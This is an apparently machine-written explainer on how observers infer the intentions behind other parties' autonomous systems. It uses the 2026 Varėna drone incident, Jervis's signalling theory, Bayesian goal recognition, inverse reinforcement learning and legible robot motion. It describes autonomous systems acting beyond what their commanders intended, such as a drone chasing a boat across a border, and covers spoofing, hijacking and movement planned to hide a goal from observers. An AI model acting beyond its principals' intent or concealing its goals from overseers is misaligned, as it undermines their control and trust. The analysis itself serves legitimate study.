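# How observers infer the intentions of other parties' autonomous systems

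## What an observer is trying to find out

An observer of another party's autonomous system is trying to infer intent, meaning the outcome that somebody is trying to bring about with the system. An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects some of its own actions after launch, without a person approving each one. It may be a drone that picks its own route, a satellite that steers itself toward another satellite, or a software agent that works through a task on other people's websites. The sender is the state, firm or person that deployed the system. The observer did not build or deploy it, has no access to its code or orders, and sees only what it does.

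A case from the Baltic shows how little information an observer may have. At 4:05 a.m. on Sunday, 13 September 2026, Lithuanian air force radar detected an object near Varėna, in southern Lithuania, moving toward the Russian region of Kaliningrad. According to Daily Baltic's *Lithuanian crisis centre chief says drone likely entered airspace* (2026), officials believed it had come from Belarus. It stayed in Lithuanian airspace for about 20 minutes and covered 60 to 70 kilometres. Residents heard it pass. Vilmantas Vitkauskas, who heads Lithuania's National Crisis Management Center, thought it was most likely an unmanned aircraft and did not rule out that it belonged to smugglers, since 22 smuggling drones had been found that month. But in kl.lt's *Matutis* (2026), the air force commander said there had been too little information to judge whether the object was a drone or a threat.

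Daily Baltic's *NKVC says Varėna object likely was not Ukrainian drone* (2026) reported that by Monday the authorities were asking whether someone had meant to provoke Lithuania or test its response. Vitkauskas now thought the object was unlikely to be a stray Ukrainian drone, because Belarus and Russia had barely reacted, and a Ukrainian drone over Belarus would probably have drawn comment. This evidence is weak, because Belarus's silence is equally consistent with a Belarusian or Russian machine and with a smuggler's drone that nobody there noticed. Nobody in Lithuania could tell whether a pilot or a program was steering the object, so the case is not evidence about autonomy itself.

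The candidate explanations also answer different questions. "Smuggler" and "Ukrainian" identify an owner, "test" identifies a purpose, and "veered off course" means that nobody intended the machine to be there.

### Three places where intent can lie

Suppose a government, the sender, has a policy of watching a disputed strait without provoking its neighbor. An officer, the operator, orders a drone unit to photograph every vessel near a certain island. The drone's software turns that order into something it can compute, such as keeping each hull in the camera frame until the image is sharp, and this becomes the machine's actual objective. When a patrol boat turns for home, the drone follows it across the border. The policy was to avoid provocation, the order included nothing about the border, and the software worked correctly, but an observer on the coast sees a foreign drone chasing a patrol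 boat.

*AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes how an autonomous system can follow its programming without any malfunction and still do something its commander would not have wanted from a person in the same position. Commanders cannot foresee every situation, and a rule that made sense at launch may not make sense an hour later. Puscas, in *AI and International Security*, a risk taxonomy for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, lists such specification problems among the safety risks of AI, along with brittleness, the tendency of a system to do well in familiar conditions and fail badly in new ones. Puscas treats deliberate attacks on a system separately, as cybersecurity risks.

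The attacks matter to an observer because they break the chain between the sender's intent and the machine's behavior at different points. Jamming drowns a radio link or a navigation signal in noise, so the machine loses its instructions or its position. Spoofing supplies a false position, so a drone that is working properly steers toward the wrong place. In both cases the objective is intact but the behavior no longer serves it, as also happens when a sensor or an engine fails. An attacker who hijacks the controls replaces the objective, and the machine's behavior then closely reflects the attacker's intent instead of the sender's.

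The orders a system is following can also differ from its government's current policy without any technical fault. CNAS gives the example of the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought after a peace treaty had ended the War of 1812, because the news had not reached them. Similarly, a drone out of radio contact may keep following its orders after its government has changed its mind, because the government has no way to call it back.

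The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, “Autonomy in Weapon Systems”* (2023) defines an unintended engagement as force that hits people or things the commanders or operators did not mean to target. It also counts unacceptable collateral damage. This definition is too narrow for an observer. The directive leaves out unarmed platforms and cyber capabilities, but CNAS points out that a nonlethal act, such as crossing into another state's territory, can also escalate a dispute. Here, "unintended engagement" means any harmful action by a system that its sender did not mean it to take.

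Under the directive, whether an engagement was unintended depends on what commanders had in mind, which the people under fire cannot observe. The directive's goal is to reduce the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the mission still succeeds, and expressly not to the lowest possible level. Even a sender that tests its weapons carefully therefore accepts some accidents, so an observer can never rule out an accident merely because the sender is competent.

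Harm and intent vary independently, which gives four combinations:

| | The sender meant it | The sender did not mean it |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful behavior** | A state flies drones over an airport to stop civilian traffic | A patrol drone fires on a neighbor's border guards because its software takes them for armed intruders |
| **Harmless behavior** | A coast guard drone searches for a missing boat close to a border | A jammed drone strays over a neutral country and comes down in an empty field |

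The observer can often see the row but has to infer the column. Even a correct inference doesn't reveal the sender's purpose, because the rows record only what happened. A flight that crosses a country only to time its air defenses damages nothing and belongs in the same cell as the search for the missing boat, although its purpose is hostile.

### Capability and attribution

Capability is what a machine could do, regardless of what anyone wants from it. In Daily Baltic's *Lithuania says drone likely crossed airspace into Kaliningrad* (2026), Vitkauskas said of the object's 20 minutes over Lithuania, "That is enough time to cause damage." The remark was about capability, and would have been equally true of a smuggler's drone with a large enough load.

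Observers rely on capability because it used to be easier to see than intent. A bomber, for example, can be recognized by its bomb bay. CNAS argues that this advantage may be shrinking, because governments will find it harder to judge what a rival's forces can do as military power moves into software. Two aircraft with identical airframes may run different code, and an update can change an aircraft's capabilities overnight. CNAS also allows that AI used for intelligence collection could have the opposite effect and make military power more transparent. In either case, observers can use capability to estimate the most harm to expect, but not whether anyone intends it. Much equipment is dual-use, meaning that it serves peaceful and hostile purposes equally well, so the most harm to expect from it is high whatever its owner intends.

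Attribution means identifying whose machine it is. *Russia waged a drone campaign in Europe* (Burrows, 2026) covered a report which concluded that Russia had likely launched drones over Europe from "shadow ships", and that the flights repeatedly disrupted civilian aviation. The report also concluded that Russia was watching military sites and testing NATO air defenses. The finding about testing concerns intent, which needs different evidence from attribution. A ship's track can link a drone to a vessel without explaining why anyone launched it.

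Attribution narrows the possible intentions. If the Lithuanians had recovered the Varėna object and found contraband, that would have nearly settled the question of intent. A Ukrainian strike drone would have suggested a navigation error, since Ukraine had no evident reason to send one there. A Russian military drone would have settled much less, because Russian drones can malfunction too, and observers would still have had to determine the sender's policy, the operator's order and the machine's objective separately. Hijacking makes inference harder still, because the registered owner's intentions no longer explain what the system does.

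### Signals and indices

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of what observers can use as evidence in relations between states in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). According to Snyder's summary in *Robert Jervis* (2000), Jervis separated signals from indices. A signal is something an actor sends for others to interpret, such as a note, a promise or a warning. Signals are easy to send, and a liar can send the same ones as an honest party. An index is something observers believe because it seems too hard to fake, or too much a part of what the actor is.

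The essay *Signals, cues and meaning* makes a related distinction based on purpose. A cue is anything that people use to infer a hidden quality, and it is a signal only if someone meant it to inform. Other cues are evidence, such as the carbon dioxide that leads a mosquito to its victim. This does not quite match Jervis's division, which depends on how hard a thing is to fake. A sender may give up something valuable precisely so that others will draw a conclusion from it, which the literature calls a costly signal. Evidence that nobody meant to give stays reliable only until the sender learns that observers are using it. Jervis also studied that problem, under the heading of manipulating indices.

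For a drone, signals include a transponder code that broadcasts its identity, navigation lights, markings, and a notice to the neighboring state before takeoff. The Varėna object gave the Lithuanians none of these. Vitkauskas told Daily Baltic that radar records a moving point at a certain speed, altitude and location. Those readings and the noise that residents heard were evidence, but they helped identify the object far more than they helped explain its purpose.

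Observers have fewer indices to go on when an aircraft has no crew. A government that sends pilots into defended airspace risks their death or capture, so an observer can reasonably conclude that the mission matters to it. Pilots also answer the radio, turn away when fighters come alongside, and know roughly what their superiors would tolerate. CNAS suggests that removing the danger to a crew may change how much risk policymakers are willing to take. If it does, a bold approach by an uncrewed aircraft is weaker evidence of resolve than the same approach by a crewed one. A menacing or reassuring flight path is also easy to stage, since it takes only a few lines in a mission file.

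The remaining indices are mostly physical or lie outside the machine. A small airframe cannot carry a large warhead, and a battery holds only so much energy. A sender that launches forty expensive aircraft has spent a lot of money. Ground crews, support ships and launch sites are harder to disguise than a route. The sender's later behavior can also be informative, such as whether it asks for the wreck back and whether the same thing happens again the next week. An observer with 20 minutes and a radar screen cannot see several of these indices, so the best ones tend to become available only after the observer has made a decision.

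Observers bring biases to such scraps of evidence. In Snyder's account, Jervis found that decision-makers tend to see what they expect to see, overestimate how far an opponent intended the harm its actions caused, and underestimate how far the opponent was reacting to them. Jervis's evidence came from dealings between governments, not encounters with machines. If the same error applies to machines, it would push observers toward the left-hand column of the table, where the sender meant it. CNAS asks whether a country should treat fire on its forces from another state's autonomous system as a message from that state's leaders or as an accident. Human troops raise the same doubt because they sometimes exceed their orders, but an autonomous system's action may not have matched any human's intention at all.

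Reading every incident charitably would not correct the bias. Snyder stresses that, in Jervis's view, perceptual errors can go in either direction and real conflicts of interest often underlie them. A sender can also call a deliberate act a malfunction.

### What it means to give a machine a goal

It is useful to say that a drone is "trying to reach Kaliningrad", whether or not the drone really tries to do anything. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of speaking the intentional stance. An observer can predict what an object will do from physics alone, or from its design, assuming that it works as its makers planned. An observer who takes the intentional stance instead treats the object as an agent, assigns it the goals and beliefs it ought to have in its situation, and expects it to do whatever would serve those goals. Dennett's usual example was a chess computer. Nobody can follow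 its circuits during a game, but a player who assumes that it wants to win and sees the board correctly will predict many of its moves.

On this view, ascribing a goal to an object means predicting what it will do when conditions change. If a crosswind pushes the drone north and it turns back south, the goal helps explain its path. A drifting balloon does not correct its course, so the wind alone explains its path. Daily Baltic reports that on 13 June 2026 the Lithuanian military issued an air-raid warning over a radar trace typical of an unmanned aircraft, and that the object proved to be a weather balloon. The stance fails when a drone is damaged or jammed, because it assumes that the machine is working. The observer then has to use the drone's design or physics to explain what it does. Even when the stance succeeds, the observer learns only the machine's objective, and must infer separately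 whether an operator ordered it or a government wanted it.

### From remote piloting to learned behavior

How much an observer can infer about intentions depends on how the machine decides what to do. The American directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. An operator who is not on board actively controls a remotely operated platform. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention, even if a supervisor can stop it. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. When and how closely a human last shaped the machine's behavior matters more to an observer than which category the weapon belongs to.

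A remotely piloted drone's movements reflect decisions made moments earlier. If the drone turns toward a ship, someone has probably just decided to turn it, and if it withdraws after a radio warning, someone has heard the warning. Most of what Jervis wrote about reading an opponent applies here, including the uncertainty about whether the person at the controls is acting on orders.

A preprogrammed flight reflects what somebody wanted at the time of launch. An observer may learn a good deal about the mission from the route, but almost nothing from the drone's failure to react. A drone that flies on through warnings and flares may have no means of detecting them, so an observer could mistake this for defiance. CNAS describes commanders who send such systems into a crisis as tying their own hands. Many remotely piloted drones also become preprogrammed in flight, switching to a stored return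 route when they lose their link. From the ground, this looks like a sudden decision.

Learned behavior is the hardest to trace back to the sender's intentions, because the sender chose the training data and the measure of success, and the training process produced the rest. CNAS notes that people may not understand what a complex system will do even when it runs on fixed rules, and that machine learning systems are often unreliable outside the narrow conditions they were designed for. A foreign patrol, a border incident or an unfamiliar warship falls outside those conditions. An odd move in a tense, novel encounter, which an observer most wants to interpret, may therefore reveal the least about what the sender wanted.

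Agents built on language models now take instructions in ordinary words as broad as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", which CNAS gave in 2021 as an example of guidance that even the most advanced AI could not understand. When this works, it brings the machine's objective closer to the sender's policy. But an observer also has to ask how the system interpreted its instructions, a question that hardly arises for a drone flying between fixed waypoints.

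## Working backwards from behavior to a goal

Goal recognition means computing which goal best explains an agent's observed actions. It is a computational version of Dennett's intentional stance, in which the observer works out what a machine would have done under each possible goal and compares the results with what it did. Early programs looked up the observed actions in a library of known plans. An observer has no such library for a rival's new drone, but may have a map and a fair idea of how the drone flies. Later programs need little more than that because they compute the plans themselves.

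Masters and Vered, in *What's the Context?*, credit three groups with reaching this idea independently around 2009. The cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum called it inverse planning and used it in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009) to model how people guess the goals of figures moving on a screen. A lot of later work builds on the version that the computer scientists Ramírez and Geffner presented in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*.

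### From a path to a probability

The observer first lists the goals that the machine might have. Each goal gets a base rate, which is how often machines of this kind have that goal before anyone has seen this one do anything. The observer then estimates how probable the observed path would be under each goal, and combines the two numbers with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | path) = P(path | goal) × P(goal) / P(path)

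P(path) is the same for every goal and only makes the probabilities add up to 1. When the observer compares two goals, it cancels, and the odds after seeing the path equal the odds before multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the probability of the path under one goal divided by its probability under the other. When the machine moves again, the observer updates the latest odds in the same way.

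The difficult term is P(path | goal). Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum relied on a principle of rationality, which *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning* (2019) paraphrases as people tending to act optimally as far as their knowledge and motor skills allow. Applied to a drone, the principle means that it probably won't waste much fuel, time or distance on the way to its goal. The likelihood therefore falls as waste grows:

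P(path | goal) ∝ exp(−β × extra cost)

extra cost = cheapest route to the goal that includes the observed steps − cheapest route to the goal overall

This formula follows from assuming that a machine picks each complete route with a probability proportional to exp(−β × cost). The probability that its route includes the observed steps is then the sum of that quantity over all routes that include them, divided by the sum over all routes. If the lowest-cost route dominates each sum, only the difference between those two routes' costs remains. Ramírez and Geffner point out that this approximation is reasonable when low-cost plans are much more likely than high-cost ones.

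The number β sets how strongly the observer expects the machine to choose low-cost routes. At β = 0, every route is equally likely, so the path gives no information about the goal. At a high β, even a small detour is strong evidence against a goal. The formula uses only the product of β and cost, so a value of β has no meaning until the observer has chosen a unit of cost.

Ramírez and Geffner subtracted a slightly different quantity, the cost of the lowest-cost plan that avoids the observed steps. In *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning*, Masters and Sardina proved that on a map the two subtractions give the same number unless every optimal route to the goal passes through the observed steps. This exception never arose in their randomly generated test problems, so they had to build one by hand. Even then, it barely changed the probabilities. One goal received 0.342 and the other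 two 0.329 each, while the simpler formula gave all three 0.333.

### A worked example

Suppose that of every 100 drones crossing a stretch of border, one is going to attack an air base and 99 are on harmless errands to a town some distance from the base. Radar picks up a drone. Its path so far would make a trip to the base 1 unit longer than the shortest route there, and a trip to the town 4 units longer than the shortest route there.

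With β = 1, the likelihood of the path is exp(−1), about 0.37, for an attack and exp(−4), about 0.018, for an errand. The likelihood ratio is exp(3), or about 20. Prior odds of 1 to 99 become about 20 to 99, so the probability of an attack is about 17% and the drone is still probably harmless.

With β = 0.2, the same path gives a ratio of exp(0.6), or about 1.8, and the probability of an attack is about 1.8%. An observer who thinks the machine navigates sloppily should learn very little from its detour. The formula is also least reliable at low β, because the optimal route no longer dominates the sums.

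The table shows how the probability of attack depends on the base rate and β when the path stays the same.

| Attacks to errands before the sighting | β = 1 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 69% | 17% |
| 1 to 99 | 17% | 1.8% |
| 1 to 999 | 2.0% | 0.2% |

Two analysts could both report 17% while disagreeing tenfold about how common attacks are.

### Adding malfunction

A broken drone isn't pursuing any goal on the list, so route costs don't predict its path. The observer has to estimate from experience how often broken drones fly like this. Suppose one in ten does, and that 100 crossings typically include 1 attack, 94 errands and 5 malfunctions. With β = 1:

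| Hypothesis | Base rate | Probability of the path | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.0037 | 14% |
| Errand | 0.94 | 0.018 | 0.0172 | 66% |
| Malfunction | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.0050 | 19% |

Malfunction is now more probable than attack, although the path fits an attack nearly four times as well. The result depends heavily on the guess of one in ten. If the guess is three in ten instead, the probability of malfunction rises to 42% and the probability of attack falls to 10%.

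Suppose the drone now corrects its course in a crosswind, as a working drone almost always would and a broken one might do one time in twenty. The probability of malfunction drops to about 1%, and the probability of attack rises back to 17%. Attack becomes more likely only because the correction nearly rules out malfunction, which was an innocent explanation. The probability of an errand rises in the same proportion, since a drone on an errand would also have corrected its course, so the correction isn't evidence of hostility.

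A single hypothesis for malfunction may not be enough. A drone with a dead engine drifts, but one following spoofed navigation signals still flies efficiently, and its track could match that of an attack perfectly. Spoofing therefore needs its own base rate and likelihood.

### How soon a path reveals a destination

Ramírez and Geffner illustrated their method with an agent that starts at the bottom of an 11-by-11 grid and wanders toward one of six goals, A to F. Its real goal is E, but its path is not the shortest route to any of the six. Their earlier method, which accepted only perfectly efficient behavior, would have ruled out all of them. With the probabilistic version and equal base rates, A, B and C are the most probable goals until step 3, C and D are the most probable after step 7, and only E remains after step 11. An observer who stopped at step 6 would have chosen the wrong goal.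 By then the path has added about 3.2 units to the length of the trip to A and about 0.8 to the trip to C, which at β = 1 makes the path about ten times more probable if the goal is C than if it is A.

They also tested the method on six sets of problems, sampling the observed actions from plans for a hidden goal. One set had 20 possible goals, each a word that an agent might be spelling with blocks. After a tenth of the actions, a program that computed exact costs left an average of six words tied for most likely, always including the right one. After half the actions, it left about two. Those calculations took roughly 20 to 24 minutes per problem. A faster program that accepted the first plan it found took under a minute, but after half the actions its top group included the right word only about half the time.

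Inferring a destination from movement on a map takes much less computation. Masters and Sardina proved that an observer can rank the possible destinations by likelihood without knowing the route the machine has taken. For each destination, the observer takes the length of the shortest route from the machine's current position and subtracts the length of the shortest route from its starting point. The destination with the lowest result is the most likely, if all were equally likely beforehand. The distance already flown doesn't affect the ranking because it adds the same amount to every total. Masters and Sardina suggest that airport security could compute a map in advance showing where a particular gate becomes the most likely destination for a person who came in through a given entrance.

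*Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* (Masters and Sardiña, 2019) adds that every goal has a radius within which it is guaranteed to be the most probable. Under the ranking rule, this radius is half the distance between two sites that are equally far from the point of entry. If the sites are 40 kilometres apart, the guarantee begins 20 kilometres from each site. The object over Varėna flew at roughly 200 kilometres an hour, which would leave the defenders about six minutes. A direct flight would reveal its destination much sooner, but a roundabout one might not.

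In all these experiments the goal is a place or a finished task, but a government usually wants to know the purpose. If bombing a base and photographing it require the same route, any detour counts equally against both purposes, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at the base rate however long the flight lasts. The route in the worked example was informative only because the town and the base lay in different directions.

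### Errors in the observer's assumptions

Because the probabilities must add up to 100%, a goal that the observer forgot to list gets no probability, and its share goes to the listed goals. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Attack Intent Inference of Hypersonic Glide Vehicle*, simulated a weapon that glides at great speed and swerves on its way to one of six targets. Their program estimates the target and a separate β for each target during the flight. It also uses a "threat value", the defender's judgment of how attractive each target is. Over 300 runs per condition, it identified the target faster and more often than a method based only on flight dynamics and one based mainly on threat values. When the simulated attacker chose targets at random, the probabilities stayed spread out longer before settling.

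All six hypotheses are attacks, and each starts with the same probability. That suits a defender who already knows that a weapon is coming, but the program could never classify an unidentified object as a test flight or a stray.

Studies of goal recognition often assume equal base rates. Masters and Vered identified 20 assumptions common in these studies and list equal base rates among the defaults. They complain that papers often leave unclear how they treat base rates. A researcher comparing two algorithms on a test problem loses little by assuming equal base rates. But the assumption would be disastrous at the border, where it raises the estimated chance of attack in the worked example from 17% to 95%.

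A machine may also plan differently than the observer assumes. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, define clearly irrational behavior as behavior that wastes effort whatever the goal. Peeling potatoes and filling a pan with water makes sense if the goal is boiled potatoes but not if it is fried eggs, so an observer who doesn't know the goal can't call it irrational. If those are the only two possible goals, heating the oven is clearly irrational because it helps with neither.

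They found that Ramírez and Geffner's formula becomes more confident as this kind of waste increases. In their simulation, an agent headed efficiently for one goal and then began flying in loops. With β = 0.1, the leading goal's probability rose from 0.42 on the first pass to 0.48 on the tenth. This happens because the original formula converts cost into likelihood using 1 / (1 + exp(β × extra cost)). When extra costs are small, the 1 in the denominator keeps the goals' probabilities closer together, but its effect shrinks as waste increases. In the border example, the original formula gives a probability of attack of about 13%. If the drone then wastes another 10 units circling, this rises to 17%, although the circling favored neither goal.

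The plain exponential used in the worked example doesn't have this fault, because waste common to every goal cancels. But an erratic machine should make the observer less sure, so Masters and Sardina also lower β as behavior deteriorates. To set β, they divide the lowest cost of reaching each goal by the lowest cost given what the agent has already done, take the highest of these ratios, and raise it to a power that the analyst chooses. A perfectly efficient agent gets a β of 1. With a power of 2, the probability of the looping agent's leading goal fell from 0.98 on the first pass to 0.34 on the tenth, almost even odds among three goals. On a zigzag path, the original formula with β = 1 gave one goal 98% and, a few moves later, a different goal more than 99%. At the same two points, the adjusted version gave those goals 63% and 60%.

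Lowering β treats every departure from the shortest route as noise, but some departures are habits. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) describes a person who always walks to the grocery store through a park to the north, although another route is just as short. If this person sets off east, a neighbor who knows the habit will conclude that they are going to work, but a program that considers only distance can't. GRAIL learns a separate pattern of behavior for each goal from recorded examples. When simulated agents favored particular routes, it recognized their goals almost perfectly, while a method that had learned only efficient behavior stayed close to chance. In a harder test with six goals and needless turns added, the programs were given 30% of each path. The simplest version of GRAIL scored 0.84 on a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.57 for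 the other method.

GRAIL learned from examples labeled with the right goal, but an air force may have years of radar tracks from a neighbor's drones without knowing what most of those flights were for. *Recognizing the Goals of Uninspectable Agents* tests a related shortage, the lack of knowledge about an agent's internal workings, and finds that it harms some recognition programs much more than others. Without that knowledge, PANDA's accuracy dropped, while AToM's stayed near its maximum.

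The observer can also misjudge what the machine is designed to minimize. A drone that avoids radar seems to wander if the observer considers only distance. A sender who wants to mislead observers may deliberately include a detour. A preprogrammed drone may follow a route that was efficient according to a map that is now out of date.

### What no amount of behavior can settle

Reinforcement learning trains a program to maximize a reward, a number attached to each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the reward from observed behavior. It doesn't need a short list of possible goals, so it might seem to solve the problem of the true goal missing from the list.

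Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), worked out which rewards are compatible with a given behavior. Their simplest case is generous to the observer, who knows what the machine would do in every situation and knows that it behaves optimally. Let R be the list of rewards, one per situation, and P* the table of probabilities for moving from each situation to every other under the machine's own behavior. Let Pₐ be the same table for some alternative action a, I the identity matrix, and γ a number below 1 that discounts future rewards. The behavior is optimal for R exactly when, for every alternative a,

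(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The expression (I − γP*)⁻¹R is the expected total future reward from each situation if the machine carries on as it is. The inequality therefore means that no other action would lead to situations with higher expected future reward. Any constant reward, including zero everywhere, satisfies it for any behavior. A great many other rewards usually satisfy it too. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the machine would lose the most reward by deviating, and preferring small rewards. These rules are sensible, but they come from the analyst and not from the behavior.

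In *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped the assumption that the agent is rational. They treat behavior as the result of a reward and a planner, the process that turns the reward into actions. The observer sees only the behavior. A drone that crosses a border and circles a radar station may be competently pursuing a reward for circling radar stations. It may equally be pursuing the opposite reward with a planner that always chooses the worst possible action, or have no reward and a planner that produces this flight regardless. All three explanations fit everything the drone has been seen to do and everything it would do in situations nobody has seen.

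Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't rule out absurd ones like these, which Armstrong and Mindermann proved are about as simple as any explanation can be. To separate a system's goals from its competence, an observer has to assume something about its competence that can't be learned from its behavior.

In practice observers do have such assumptions. Engineers don't build autopilots to do the worst thing possible, so an air force can rule that out at once. It is much harder to tell whether a drone that crossed the border was a capable one sent across deliberately or a poor one meant to stay on its own side. Both could produce the same track, and more tracks from the same drone might not settle the question. Other evidence could, such as a recovered autopilot or the drone type's record in calm weather over its own territory. Nam and colleagues could estimate β together with the target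 only because they had fixed the list of targets, the threat values and the flight dynamics in advance.

When an observer knows how a machine steers, inference can be very fast. *Rao-Blackwellized particle filter for agent's intention inference*, by Wang, Guralnik and Dixon, describes intent by three quantities: the center of the target area, its radius, and the time by which the agent means to arrive. Their program starts with 1,200 random guesses, called particles, each combining a center, a radius and a time. For each guess, it predicts the agent's next position, corrects the prediction with the noisy measurement, and gives more weight to guesses whose predictions came close. From time to time it discards the worst guesses, copies the best, and adds a few new random ones.

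In 100 simulated runs, with deadlines of at least 20 seconds, the program settled on the intent after 3.3 seconds on average. Its final errors averaged about 0.23 metres in position and 0.73 seconds in arrival time. These good results came from a favourable test, in which the simulated agents followed the same law of motion that the program assumed. They approached the target at a speed proportional to the remaining distance, with small disturbances. An observer tracking a foreign drone with an unknown guidance program could not count on such a match.

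Wang and colleagues also warn against reducing the result to a single answer, and their program keeps the whole probability distribution. If three targets are far apart and almost equally likely, the top guess is probably wrong, and the average of the three may be a spot where nobody is going.

### Acting to find out

So far the observer has only watched, but in active goal recognition it chooses actions partly for what they will reveal. *Active Goal Recognition* (Amato and Baisero, 2019) starts from the fact that observation uses limited resources, since a camera that follows one object can't follow another. It combines the observer's search for information with its other tasks in a single planning problem.

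*Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2025) considers an observer whose only task is to identify an agent's goal. It begins with an observer who can place one sensor in the path of an agent with two possible destinations. A sensor on the shared part of the route will probably detect the agent but reveal nothing about where it is going. A sensor beyond the fork is useful even if it detects nothing, because that suggests the agent is going to the other destination.

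Their program therefore tracks the agent's possible positions and goals together, so failing to see the agent also counts as evidence. It scores how certain its estimate of the goal is by adding the squares of the goals' probabilities. Three equally likely goals score 0.33, while probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 score 0.66. It then simulates possible moves and picks one with a high expected score over time.

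In tests on small grids, an observer with a limited field of view had to find an agent and identify which of three goals it was pursuing. When the agent started nearby, a planning program ended up giving the true goal a probability above 50% in 82% of runs. A simpler rule of always moving toward the agent's most likely position did equally well. An observer that moved at random and learned only from direct sightings succeeded in 24% of runs. On a larger grid with a distant agent, the simple rule succeeded in 60% of runs and the planning program in only 30%, because the program looked just four moves ahead on average. Most of the benefit came from treating not seeing the agent as evidence, and elaborate planning added little.

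The agents in these tests never reacted to the observer. An air force can also hail an aircraft, get out of its way or block it, and learn from how it responds. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Inferring Adversarial Intent with Automated Exploratory Behaviors* proposes that robots do this kind of probing, which it calls "a form of automatic hypothesis testing", but reports no results. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Gall, Ruml and Keren that assumes the observer can see everything and lets it change the environment so that an agent has to reveal its goal earlier.

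By Bayes' rule, a probe is useful only if the probability of a given response differs between hypotheses. The drone in the earlier example had a 14% chance of being an attack, 66% an errand and 19% a malfunction. Suppose that a drone on an errand would answer a radio call 70% of the time, and that an attacking or broken drone would answer only 10% of the time. If nobody answers, the probability of an attack rises to about 26% and that of a malfunction to about 35%. The ratio between them doesn't change, so the silence makes an errand less likely but doesn't help separate an attack from a malfunction.

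An observer could place an aircraft across the drone's path to test whether it is drifting or working. A drifting drone would keep drifting, whereas a working one might go around, and its new heading would help show whether it was bound for the base or the town. An observer can also move aside to test whether the drone has an objective involving the observer. If a patrol ship changes course and the drone flies straight on, the ship was merely in its way, but if the drone turns to follow, it has some objective involving the ship.

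Probing works only on a machine that can detect the probe. A drone with no receiver will stay silent whatever its goal is, so its silence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the observer's estimate.

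## Movement that hides a goal and movement that reveals it

A sender who knows that someone is watching can choose a machine's path to influence the probability that the observer assigns to the true goal at each moment, P(true goal | path so far). Researchers who want a robot's goal to be easy to infer look for routes that raise this probability early, while researchers who study deception look for routes that keep it low. Both usually start from the likelihood formula in the previous section, which gives a path a lower likelihood for a goal if the path is an unnecessarily long way to reach it.

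Suppose two sites lie 10 kilometres ahead of the point where a drone enters an observer's airspace, one 2 kilometres left of centre and the other 2 kilometres right. The drone is going to the right-hand site. The observer initially considers both sites equally likely and uses β = 1, with distance in kilometres. The table shows the probability the observer assigns to the right-hand site when the drone is 2.5, 5 and 7.5 kilometres forward of its entry point.

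| Route | Length | At 2.5 km | At 5 km | At 7.5 km | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the site | 10.2 km | 56% | 68% | 85% | 0.65 |
| Through a point 3 km right of center, halfway | 10.9 km | 68% | 88% | 93% | 0.79 |
| Up the middle for 8 km, then right | 10.8 km | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Through a point 3 km left of center, halfway | 12.9 km | 32% | 12% | 35% | 0.26 |

### Predictable and legible motion

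Most people would expect a drone going to the right-hand site to fly straight there, but a different route would make its destination clearer. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes these two qualities. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compares this distinction to handwriting. People write predictably in a diary, out of habit and with little effort, and legibly when somebody else has to read the page.

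They score legibility by averaging the observer's belief in the true goal over the whole trip:

legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) makes early moments count more. One choice is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the trip, so the weight falls steadily to zero on arrival. The scores in the table approximate this using only the three checkpoints, with weights of 3, 2 and 1. Bending to the right adds 7% to the distance and raises the score from 0.65 to 0.79.

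Dragan and Srinivasa's program starts from the most predictable route and adjusts it step by step to raise its legibility score. It bends the path away from the wrong target, and bends it more when the targets are close together, although nobody programmed it to exaggerate. With three targets in a row, the most legible route to the middle one is direct, because a bend either way would suggest one of the others. The program will also pass closer to an obstacle than people expect if that makes the intended target clearer. A drone that turns away from an air base to reassure the base's defenders could alarm the crew of a radar station on the other side.

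The researchers tested these ideas on 432 people recruited online, who watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human arm. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew which of two objects the character was reaching for. On a score that rewarded early correct answers, legible motion averaged 6.75 and predictable motion 5.73, while random guessing would have given about 2.5. The choice of path explained only about 2% of the variation in scores. The other participants rated how well the motion matched their expectations, and for HERB they rated the supposedly predictable path no higher than the legible one. The researchers then asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the object, and each described a different motion. One thought its hand was too big to go straight there, and another thought it would move one joint at a time.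 If people disagree this much about a robot arm, a sender can't be sure what a foreign air force expects of a new drone.

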